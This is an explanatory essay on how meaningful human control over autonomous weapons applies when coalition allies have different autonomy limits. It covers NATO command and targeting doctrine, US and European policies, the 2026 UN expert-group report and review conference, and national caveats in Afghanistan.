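# Meaningful human control when coalition partners impose different limits on autonomy

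## Coalitions, autonomous weapons and the meanings of control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand and influence a use of force enough to be answerable for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and engage targets without further human action. States disagree about whether to use the phrase and what it means. Each also has its own autonomy limit, a rule on what a machine may do in an attack without a person's decision.

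A state that fights alone can apply its own limit on autonomy to all its operations. This is much harder in a coalition, because allies pool radars, intelligence, targeting software and headquarters staff, and three or four of them may have contributed to a single strike. How much control a person had over that strike, and which state that person served, depends on how the coalition divides authority over its forces. It also depends on the meaning of "control", which soldiers, lawyers and engineers define quite differently.

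### Command in a coalition

Coalition commanders have less authority over foreign troops than national commanders have over their own. In *AJP-01*, NATO's most general statement of doctrine, "full command" covers every aspect of operations and administration and exists only within a national service. Nations delegate more limited authority to the coalition. Under operational command, the commander may assign missions, deploy units and move forces from one subordinate to another. Under operational control, the commander may direct forces only for specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or place, and may not split a unit and employ its parts separately. Tactical command and tactical control are lower still and cover particular tasks and local movements.

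Even this smaller grant has conditions. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), each nation sets the function, time and location for which it lends its forces, and no commander can delegate more authority than he or she received. The troops remain under their own nation's full command, including for discipline, and a national chain of command often runs alongside the coalition's. Britain, for instance, normally appoints a national contingent commander when it joins a coalition. A foreign commander can therefore order an infantry company to hold a bridge, but the company's superiors at home can still order it back to barracks.

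Rules of engagement are the orders that say when, where and how forces may use force. In a NATO operation, they are authorised by the North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide by consensus. A commander at any level may ask for a change, but only the Council can grant it. Every contingent also remains subject to its own country's law on the use of force, and governments add national caveats, which restrict what their forces may do in the operation. NATO insists on early notice of caveats because they can change how a commander carries out a mission. For example, some member states do not allow deadly force to protect property, so a commander may have to consider nationality when choosing soldiers to guard a fuel depot. A country's limit on autonomy can reach the commander in the same way, as another national rule to plan around.

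### The targeting chain

The targeting chain is the series of steps from detecting an object to attacking it and assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a slow version, a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and produces lists of approved targets, and several quicker ones for use in the field. The version for targets that turn up or move during an operation has seven steps:

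1. Find: sensors and intelligence detect something that may deserve attention.
2. Fix: staff identify it, locate it precisely, make a first estimate of the risks and work out how much time they have.
3. Track: sensors follow it, so that the identification stays good and staff can see how civilians move around it.
4. Target: staff check the rules of engagement and the restrictions on civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain final approval.
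5. Engage: the weapon attacks while staff watch the surroundings.
6. Exploit: forces use any opening that the attack has created.
7. Assess: analysts judge whether the attack had the intended effect and whether to repeat it.

Final approval comes in the fourth step. Whoever gives it needs what NATO calls target engagement authority, which a commander may delegate downwards depending on the kind of target, the risk and the civilian harm that staff expect. The headquarters for air, land and sea forces must also account for "any caveats expressed by national representatives". (The 2021 edition dropped the older term "red card holder", the name for a national officer who can refuse his or her country's part in a strike.)

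Before the approving officer decides, other people and machines, many of which may be foreign, have already determined what the object is, where it is, and which of several candidates deserves attention first. NATO cannot itself measure target coordinates precisely and relies on member states to do so. It uses the American method for estimating civilian harm. An officer who approves a strike in step four relies on information that others put together in steps one to three, and usually has no time to re-examine it.

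### Remotely operated, advisory and autonomous systems

The simplest way to tell these systems apart is to ask where in the chain the last human decision falls.

With a remotely operated weapon, a person still decides whether to fire. Britain's Reaper drone is an example. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, reproduces a government answer to Parliament stating that Reaper "is not an autonomous system", that every use of its weapons depends on commands from the flight crew, and that the crew follow the same rules of engagement as the crews of manned aircraft. By October 2012, the Reaper crews had used 293 missiles and 52 bombs under those rules.

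An advisory system informs the person who decides. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe software that merges data from many sensors into one picture for a commander but makes no recommendations. They grant that it still influences the commander's thinking, as all other information does. Software that classifies objects and ranks them as targets has more influence, because a busy officer starts at the top of the list. It is still advisory as long as a person makes the choice.

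With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes before the target has been found. The most widely cited definition, from the US Defense Department's 2023 directive, is a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Someone activates the weapon with a description of what to attack, and perhaps where and for how long, and it then finds and attacks targets that fit. Anti-missile guns on ships and some artillery shells with their own sensors already work this way, as Article 36 pointed out in 2013.

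The same aircraft can belong in any of the three groups. A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned systems described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. An ally inspecting the drone on the runway could not tell whether its owner had taken that step.

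### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" also goes back to that doctrine note. In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet the ministry's own note held that an attack without any human authorisation could be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system properly assessed the law of war and satisfied the rules of engagement. The following month, Article 36 compared the two statements and concluded that a promise of "human control" meant little on its own, since somebody always sets some parameters for any machine. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people planning an attack would need to know the situation in the target area, why a specific object had been identified as a target, what the mission was for, and what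 the weapon would do there, immediately and later. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. States were about to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the convention, which restricts particular conventional weapons.

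Article 36 (2016) gave a fuller answer, which starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, is not exercising meaningful control. From these premises, the group developed the components that human control usually has in this debate.

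Meaningful human control depends partly on understanding the system. The technology has to be predictable and reliable, and its users have to know how it works, including which kinds of object it will treat as targets, even those the commander doesn't intend to attack.

The argument for limits on target, area and time is based on predictability, which depends on both the weapon and its surroundings. The larger the area and the longer the weapon operates, the more can change after the commander's decision. People can arrive, vehicles can leave, and the commander's own aims can shift. In equally complex surroundings, more area and more time therefore always mean less control, but a commander may know a wide stretch of open sea better than a few streets on land. Existing weapons already differ enormously in the area they cover and how long they operate. Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that destroys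 itself on its target, can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars.

Because information goes out of date, a system that runs for a long time may need somebody who can intervene to stop it. Article 36 also extended accountability beyond the commander, to the people who produce and maintain the technology and to those who supply information about the target area. In a coalition, some of those people will work for another government.

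All of this applies to the "individual attack", which is a loosely defined unit. The law of war requires human judgement about whether the target of each attack is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. But one attack may include several target objects, and there is no agreed limit on their number, the area covered or the duration. The group feared that autonomy would expand what counts as one attack until a single judgement covered what used to be a whole operation.

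Critics have mostly objected to the word "meaningful". Article 36 was relaxed about the choice of adjective and conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes a more useful complaint. It observes that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the end of the phrase. The object of control could then be the weapon system, its critical functions or the attack, so two delegations could agree on the wording while meaning different things.

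Heather Roff, who worked on meaningful human control with Article 36's Richard Moyes from 2014, thinks much of the later debate has misread the concept. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argues that human control always meant the processes and rules that people set up before a war and apply during and after it. She says it could not have meant physical control of the weapon, because nobody has that over an arrow after its release. She also thinks the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" means much the same thing. She says Moyes privately called his own phrase a "political concept", designed to get states to negotiate.

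Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states an intent, sets the limits of risk and leaves execution to subordinates, some of them machines. They object that the older idea assumes simple machines and a micromanaging human. This objection doesn't seem to apply to Roff's version, since a commander who bounds an attack in advance is not micromanaging. It has more force against a rule that a person must approve every engagement. Meanwhile, the UN expert group on these weapons has moved on to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which settles no more than the earlier wording.

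### Four things called control

That debate concerns only a person's control over a weapon. In a coalition, "control" also refers to three other relationships, and a state can have any one of these four kinds of control without the others.

An air force pilot on exchange may fly an ally's drone from the ally's base. The pilot who fires the weapon is the home state's own officer, which meets even a strict standard of human control. But the home state cannot decide where the drone goes, and the host owns the images on the pilot's screen. If the home state has put the pilot wholly at the host's disposal, the law will probably treat a strike as the host's act.

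A general who runs a coalition headquarters may hold operational control over another country's drone squadron and can send it to a particular valley on a particular night, but does not release its weapons and cannot discipline its crew. The squadron's own country keeps the imagery and the software, and the crew ordinarily continue to act for that country in law.

In the law of state responsibility, "effective control" is a test for when a state is responsible for the conduct of people outside its own forces. A government that plans and directs a particular raid by a foreign militia may meet this test even if it has no command position in any headquarters, no soldier near a weapon and no right to the information the militia's scouts gather. In practice, the legal and military terms are sometimes mixed. NATO, for example, refers to a commander's "effective operational control" over the effects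 of a cyber operation, which combines "effective control" with the military term "operational control".

Another form of control is a data owner's power to share data, withhold it or attach conditions. Staff need technical data on a weapon's effects to estimate how many civilians a strike may harm. According to NATO, typically only the states that employ the weapon hold such data, and other members may lack access to it. A state that has it can therefore delay an ally's estimate by withholding the data, without commanding anyone, firing a weapon or bearing legal responsibility for the militia or squadron involved.

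### States A, B and C

In a hypothetical coalition, three allies have different limits on autonomy, and each supplies one part of a strike.

| State | Its autonomy limit | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A person must approve every engagement | Software that classifies and ranks targets |
| B | A machine may engage vehicles and people inside an approved area of 10 km by 10 km, for 30 minutes | The armed drone |
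| C | Machines may engage objects but never people | The radar |

An officer from B approves an area and launches the drone. Twenty-five minutes later, C's radar detects something moving inside the area. A's software classifies it as a military truck and ranks it first. The result goes to the drone, which fires, although nobody has approved an attack on that particular truck. B is the firing state, and A and C are contributing states.

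B's officer exercised some control, since the approval fixed the kinds of target, the area and the time, but it is less clear how much. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour, so the truck could have been far outside the area when the officer gave the approval. To know about all the traffic that might arrive in time, the officer would have needed information on roughly 4,100 square kilometres, about forty times the approved area. B's limit does not require anyone to watch the drone or to be able to call it off. The debate over meaningful human control has left open whether the half hour counts as one attack or a series of them.

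A's rule requires a person's approval, and nobody gave it, but A did not fire the weapon. The rule might cover only A's own weapons, or any engagement that A's software helps to bring about, and a rule written with national forces in mind may well not specify which. C permits attacks on objects, and a truck is an object, but trucks have drivers, and C's radar showed only that something was moving.

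Suppose, finally, that the coalition commander is a general from A with operational control over B's drones. The general has then directed a squadron to fly a mission that A's rule would forbid to A's own aircraft. B had the weapon, C owned the radar data, and A owned the software and held the command. Each government can fairly argue that its forces kept to its limit, so it is unclear whose limit applies.

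## What each ally requires of the human

States A, B and C had clear limits because they were hypothetical. Real governments tend to publish a phrase, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "context-appropriate human involvement". An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three such phrases among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law of war. It is hard to tell from the phrases alone whether two officers who follow different ones would ever make different decisions, because that depends on the definitions and procedures behind each phrase. The American definitions and procedures are public and unusually detailed.

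### The American directive

US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require anyone to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets. "Judgment" means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually afterwards. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper stated that the right level can vary by weapon, type of warfare and function within a single weapon.

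The directive's definitions restrict a commander more than its headline phrase does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks or one flotilla, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. If a crew sends a weapon to look for any tank of that model, the weapon is autonomous, and the department's top officials must normally approve it twice.

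Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. Before the weapon enters service, three officials at the same level check it again, this time considering test results, training and a full legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the environment restarts the process. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need", but since the defence act for 2026 the department has had to notify Congress of any waiver.

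The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. State B's 10 km square and half an hour would be acceptable in principle, and so would a much larger area, if the commander intended it and the reviewers had approved a weapon that could stay within it.

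The directive also does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people, but it makes them harder to approve. Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, every system exempt from the senior review is for use against materiel, so an autonomous weapon meant to attack people has to go through the review or obtain a waiver.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a human selects the targets. The directive does not use it, and includes an approval procedure for weapons that operate without such a person. An ally who relied on the official's description would expect humans to select targets for American weapons more often than the policy requires.

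The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It keeps commanders accountable and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it does not contain the phrase "human judgment". A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked what the department would do to reduce those risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise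 judgment.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. That week, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The department could have revised the directive without publishing the new text. It must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but it need not tell allies. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also observes that the department says little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

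The Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan for a new four-star headquarters that would start work by October 2027 and build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply.

Congress may define "appropriate levels of human judgment" before the Pentagon does. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the panel's bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its action, and that the weapon has fail-safes for manual control and keeps records of how it selected targets. If the bill became law, the standard would include the ability to intervene during an attack, which the directive requires only for some weapons.

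### European positions

Gerald Mako's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (Lieber Institute, 2026) compares the main European positions. Britain has told the UN Secretary-General that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It defines these as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. So this statement would not rule out a munition that finds its own target, provided that the operator's earlier decisions were enough human involvement for the context. Britain accepts that the involvement must amount to meaningful human control, but it resists fixed thresholds. Mako places Britain closer to the United States than to France or Germany.

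France would ban "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", meaning systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would permit "partially autonomous" ones if people keep sufficient control over the weapon's life as a whole, including when they program it and define the framework in which it will operate. The ban probably excludes few weapons that a French commander would want, since few officers have a use for one completely outside their chain of command.

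Germany works closely with France in the UN talks and supports the same two-part scheme, a ban on some systems and regulation of the rest, but its language is stricter. It says humans must make the decision over life and death, and it regards this as a requirement of existing law. The armed forces' own guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal systems outside meaningful human oversight. Yet Germany also holds that the necessary level of control depends on the weapon and the context, and it counts control built into the design as well as control in use. The published position does not seem to settle whether the decision over life and death is the decision to launch a weapon or the decision to strike a particular vehicle.

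Mako mentions the Netherlands only as one of the states that prefer a flexible, context-based formula and existing law to a rigid definition. Belgium has focused on securing a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it was one of seven states that proposed negotiations in November 2026 on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

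The European Defence Fund makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a binding condition of its grants to companies across the EU. A Franco-German drone project that wants the funding has to meet this condition, regardless of the two defence ministries' views on the phrase.

### The UN expert group's text

Most of these allies have also had to negotiate common wording in the UN expert group, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus. The group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of talks. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states backed the report. It contains elements for a future instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states agreed on possible contents before agreeing whether the instrument would be a treaty.

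The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it:

- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- The users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
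- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The list contains no figures. The draft also prohibited any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. In a working paper on the next version, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argued that this prohibition puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

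In the last week of talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript, shows that delegations spent much of an afternoon on the change. Israel welcomed the new order because the old wording, read as one idea, suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain, which regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, alongside limits on the system itself, also welcomed the change. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns.

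Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text still made clear that humans exercise control. Greece added that they must do so under an appropriate human chain of command. Canada also preferred the original order and gave the fullest account of what it thinks judgment is for. In its view, people use judgment to determine what is necessary to keep the anticipated effects of an attack lawful, and may then exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during the attack.

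The word "indirectly" probably matters more than the order of the nouns. Bangladesh quoted the draft as saying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", and worried that the human role could become remote or procedural. If indirect control is enough, a boundary that an officer programs into a drone in the morning can count as control over an attack in the afternoon. The Red Cross did not object to indirect control in principle. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not always require direct control of the weapon.

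The delegations disagreed much more sharply about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The Red Cross called them a minimum baseline and said they all apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It also asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements to the text. It wanted targets restricted to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, since a building that is military only because of its present use may be civilian again when the weapon arrives. Canada said it did not believe the measures were "existing or cumulative obligations". On that reading, an officer may decide that a tight boundary makes a recall function unnecessary, whereas the Red Cross would require both the limits and some means of deactivation.

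A few hours before adoption, the chair defined a lethal autonomous weapon by what the system "is capable of", regardless of its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. He also distinguished between a class of targets, within which the machine picks the objects to attack, and a specific group that the people running the attack have chosen themselves. His definition covers a weapon that picks from a class. The American directive makes almost exactly the same distinction and also gives the example of a particular formation.

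The two definitions treat capability differently, because the American semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon "is intended" to do rather than what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to engage. American procedures could treat the drone as semi-autonomous on that basis, while the UN definition would seem to cover it.

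At the same session, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. It said references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a machine may act by itself "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including to protect itself and to navigate. Turkey also denied that the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data, which could matter to an ally that wants to know how a Turkish drone distinguishes a truck from a bus.

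Turkey made a reservation about weapons reviews because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States is not a party either, but Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece and Canada are. Turkey said it would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and that its consent did not turn the report's wording into customary law that binds everyone.

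In a transcript of the September meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the adopted report includes the definition, the requirement of control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability. He called it a "monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report and added that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. The text, which Russia, Turkey and Austria can all accept, leaves a great deal to national policy.

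### Differences that would change a decision

The table sets out the national positions. A dash means that the statements described above do not address the point.

| State | Must a person approve each attack? | May the machine target people? | Limits on area and time | Who reviews the weapon? | Law or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Not banned, but the weapon needs senior review or a waiver | No figures; must match the commander's and operator's intentions | Government lawyers; for most autonomous weapons, three senior officials, twice | Policy |
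| Britain | Depends on context | — | No fixed thresholds | Britain, under Protocol I | Policy |
| France | Not if people keep sufficient control in other ways | — | Part of the operational framework that people define | France, under Protocol I | Policy; wants a legal instrument |
| Germany | Humans decide over life and death, but perhaps not attack by attack | Only if a human makes that decision | Depends on the weapon and context | Germany, under Protocol I | Policy, which Germany derives from existing law |
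| Netherlands | Depends on context | — | — | The Netherlands, under Protocol I | Policy |
| Belgium | — | — | — | Belgium, under Protocol I | Wants negotiated rules |
| Turkey | No, if a person has authorised the mission parameters | — | Whatever those parameters contain | Turkey, under its own obligations | Policy; accepts no new legal duty |
| Canada | No, if indirect control is enough in the context | — | Depends on context | Canada, under Protocol I | Policy |

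None of these positions clearly includes State A's rule that a person must approve every engagement, and none sets a limit in minutes or square kilometres. Much of the apparent disagreement is about vocabulary. "Judgment", "involvement" and "control" all allow for decisions people make before launch, and how strict each term is depends on the context. Two hard cases help show what disagreement remains beyond vocabulary.

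A warship's automatic missile defence is the easier case. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 km away, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in just over 80 seconds, and several may come at once. The crew switch the system to automatic when they expect an attack, and it selects and fires at whatever matches its settings.

The American directive exempts almost exactly this case from senior review. The exemption covers supervised systems that defend a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging materiel. It includes networked defence and does not specify that the platform must be American. Turkey's statement expressly protects self-defence functions. A British, French or Canadian captain can point to the decision to switch the system on, the settings and the chain of command to show human control. Germany's rule should cause no difficulty either, because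 the target is a missile with nobody on board. The allies would make the same decision, though they would describe it differently in the log.

Some changes to the rules would end this agreement. In the UN talks, Singapore objected to a proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". It argued that a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. A state that applied the proposal literally might have to switch off the system that protects its ship. The case also changes if the system may shoot at crewed aircraft, because Germany would then consider the decision one over life and death.

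The loitering munition is a harder case. Suppose a brigade commander wants to send one over a valley for half an hour to find and destroy enemy armoured vehicles. Under American policy, the need for senior review depends on how the commander describes the target. If scouts have found a particular formation and the commander selects it, the munition can count as semi-autonomous and needs no such review. If the order is to attack any vehicle of a certain model, the munition is an autonomous weapon, and the commander may use it only if the senior officials have approved it for that purpose or the deputy secretary has granted a waiver. With that approval, no one else has to look at the vehicle before the munition strikes.

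Even the clearer half of that distinction can fail in the field. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the attack on a formation the commander chose becomes close to a search for a type of vehicle, and the semi-autonomous weapon becomes autonomous even though no one has changed it.

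Turkey's stated position would allow the search if a person had authorised the parameters. Canada's would allow it if indirect control was enough to keep the expected effects lawful, and Britain's and France's probably would on similar grounds. Germany's might not, depending on how a commander reads "the decision over life and death". Because vehicles have crews, a commander who takes this to mean a decision about each vehicle must keep an operator watching and cannot use the munition if the enemy jams the radio link. A commander who takes it to mean the decision to launch can send the munition into the same valley as the other allies. The two readings of German policy can therefore lead to different outcomes for the people in the vehicle.

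Allies with the same principles can also end up using a weapon at different times because their approval procedures differ. An American brigade may have to wait for officials in Washington to approve a munition that a neighbouring allied brigade already has, or it may get a waiver and use the weapon first.

Outsiders would find it difficult to check which rule an ally had followed. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2 drone and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes in full. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. STM disputes this. Knowing the drone's technical abilities could not settle the dispute, because the answer depended on how its users had chosen to operate it.

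### The November 2026 conference

A conference of the convention's member states, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. The allies wanted different outcomes. Belgium and its six partners (Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for negotiations on a rulebook. France and Germany had been ready to negotiate since September 2025, when they and 37 other states declared an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. France wanted any negotiations to stay within the convention. Britain had not signed that declaration. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, it asked for a new mandate that built on the report, kept the consensus and could "command broad support", but it did not call for a treaty.

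The United States opposed binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March. Russia has taken the same position. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported on the opening day that both looked set to resist the push for negotiations. Turkey had already stated in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. NATO members were therefore divided on the main question, with Belgium asking for legal rules that the United States and Turkey did not want.

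By the middle of the week, a large majority of the convention's 128 parties supported binding rules, by Stop Killer Robots' own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

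The mandate runs to 2028 and leaves the instrument's legal status open, so the result could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty. Allies who fight together before 2028 will do so under the national policies in the table, unless they agree otherwise among themselves.

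## National caveats and how coalitions worked around them

Coalitions dealt with incompatible national limits on force long before anyone drafted limits on autonomy. Governments sent troops to Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan with orders not to leave a province, not to attack first, or not to act without first consulting their capitals. Governments classify most of these caveats, but the officers who had to plan around them have discussed them extensively.

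### What counts as a caveat

A caveat is easiest to recognise when compared with the coalition's own rules of engagement. Fermann's *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces* treats those rules as a yardstick, and Fermann and Frost-Nielsen's *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) uses it to separate two kinds of caveat. If the coalition allows its troops to attack an armed group that is preparing an ambush, but one government allows its own troops only to return fire, that government has made a direct reservation on the use of force. Indirect reservations limit the tasks a contingent may take on or where it may go. They can also limit the use of force, because troops who never leave their base seldom have to decide whether to shoot.

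Germany used a direct caveat in Afghanistan. When NATO changed the rules there to allow more offensive operations, Germany did not block the consensus but added "special remarks" saying that its own troops would stay out of such operations, according to *NATO at War*, a 2009 conference paper by the political scientists Auerswald and Saideman. "Caveat" had become an accusation by then, and German officers told them that Germany had no caveats, only some restrictions.

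Caveats apply only once a government has decided to take part. *National restrictions in multinational military operations* (Mello, 2019) separates them from the laws and votes that can keep a country out. Finland and Ireland, for example, require a UN mandate before they send troops. Mello cites a survey of 49 democracies in which 21 gave parliament a veto before any deployment, though four of them later reduced that power. The two kinds of restriction can be connected. Germany and Norway had legal and political reasons to avoid offensive action over Kosovo in 1999, and they joined the air campaign with aircraft that did not bomb. The German Tornados carried missiles against air-defence radars, and Norway ruled out ground attacks for its F-16s.

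*Coping with Caveats in Coalition Warfare* (Fermann, 2018) distinguishes caveats from token contributions, in which a reluctant ally sends only a few medics, staff officers or some money. Caveats matter more to a commander because they restrict a substantial force that looks usable on paper.

A lack of equipment can be hard to distinguish from a caveat. A contingent without helicopters cannot fly to a neighbour's aid, whatever its orders, but governments choose what to send, and sometimes they do so to limit what their troops can be asked to do. *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of Auerswald and Saideman's 2014 book (it shares its title with the earlier paper), describes the American Apache helicopters sent to Albania during the Kosovo campaign. NATO commanders thought they were the best weapon against Serb ground forces. Washington did not want a ground war, so it put the crews through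 a long training programme and delayed the ground spotters they needed. The Apaches never fought. A useful test is whether a unit could do the job tomorrow if permission arrived tonight. By early June 1999, Washington had probably made sure that the Apaches could not.

### Place, task, approval and data

Most of the caveats that officers complained about in Afghanistan limited where troops could go. General Rick Hillier, a Canadian who commanded the NATO force in 2004, repeatedly said the most important question about any contingent was whether it could operate south of the Hindu Kush, where the fighting was heavier.

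Other caveats restricted what troops could do. Some contingents could only defend themselves, and some could not operate at night or in snow. One country would not let its troops join missions alongside those of a historical rival. An American officer told Auerswald and Saideman that at least one ally would not carry Afghans, even wounded ones, in its helicopters. In Iraq, the Japanese could not guard their own perimeter and relied on the Dutch to do it.

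A government may also permit a task only if someone at home approves it each time. In 2002, Canadian ground commanders, bomber pilots and special forces in Afghanistan needed advance approval for any mission that might cause collateral damage. In practice, the battle group had to telephone Canada whenever it left its base.

Data caveats have had less attention, although they matter most for shared targeting. Germany's mandate for the NATO force excluded the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation in the same country. German reconnaissance aircraft took pictures for NATO, but Germany could not distribute them if a recipient might use them for counter-terrorism. The United States and Britain, the largest contributors to the NATO force, took part in both operations. As Auerswald and Saideman point out, Germany might therefore share a picture with only some of its NATO partners, or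 with none.

NATO can plan around caveats it knows about. Its staffs have kept spreadsheets of each contingent's declared restrictions since at least the Bosnian operation of the 1990s. Undeclared restrictions emerge when something goes wrong. Several NATO officers thought the violence in Mitrovica after Kosovo declared independence in 2008 had revealed restrictions that nobody had mentioned. Officers also described "soft caveats", which deployed units impose on themselves because they expect trouble at home if an operation goes badly. Governments cannot declare these because they have never written them down. More than one senior commander called the unstated restrictions "insidious". In November 2005, NATO's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from member states, called for fewer caveats overall but emphasized eliminating the undeclared ones.

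### The Afghan record

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) began in Kabul under a UN mandate at the end of 2001. NATO took it over in August 2003 and extended it across Afghanistan by 2006, which brought troops sent for peacekeeping much closer to a war.

ISAF is usually said to have had between 50 and 80 caveats. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) attributes this figure to two NATO generals, one speaking in 2006 and the other in 2008. The figure covers only known restrictions, and Saideman and Auerswald say nobody knows how many informal ones there were. Fermann cites an 80-page document in which NATO generals described 70 restrictions.

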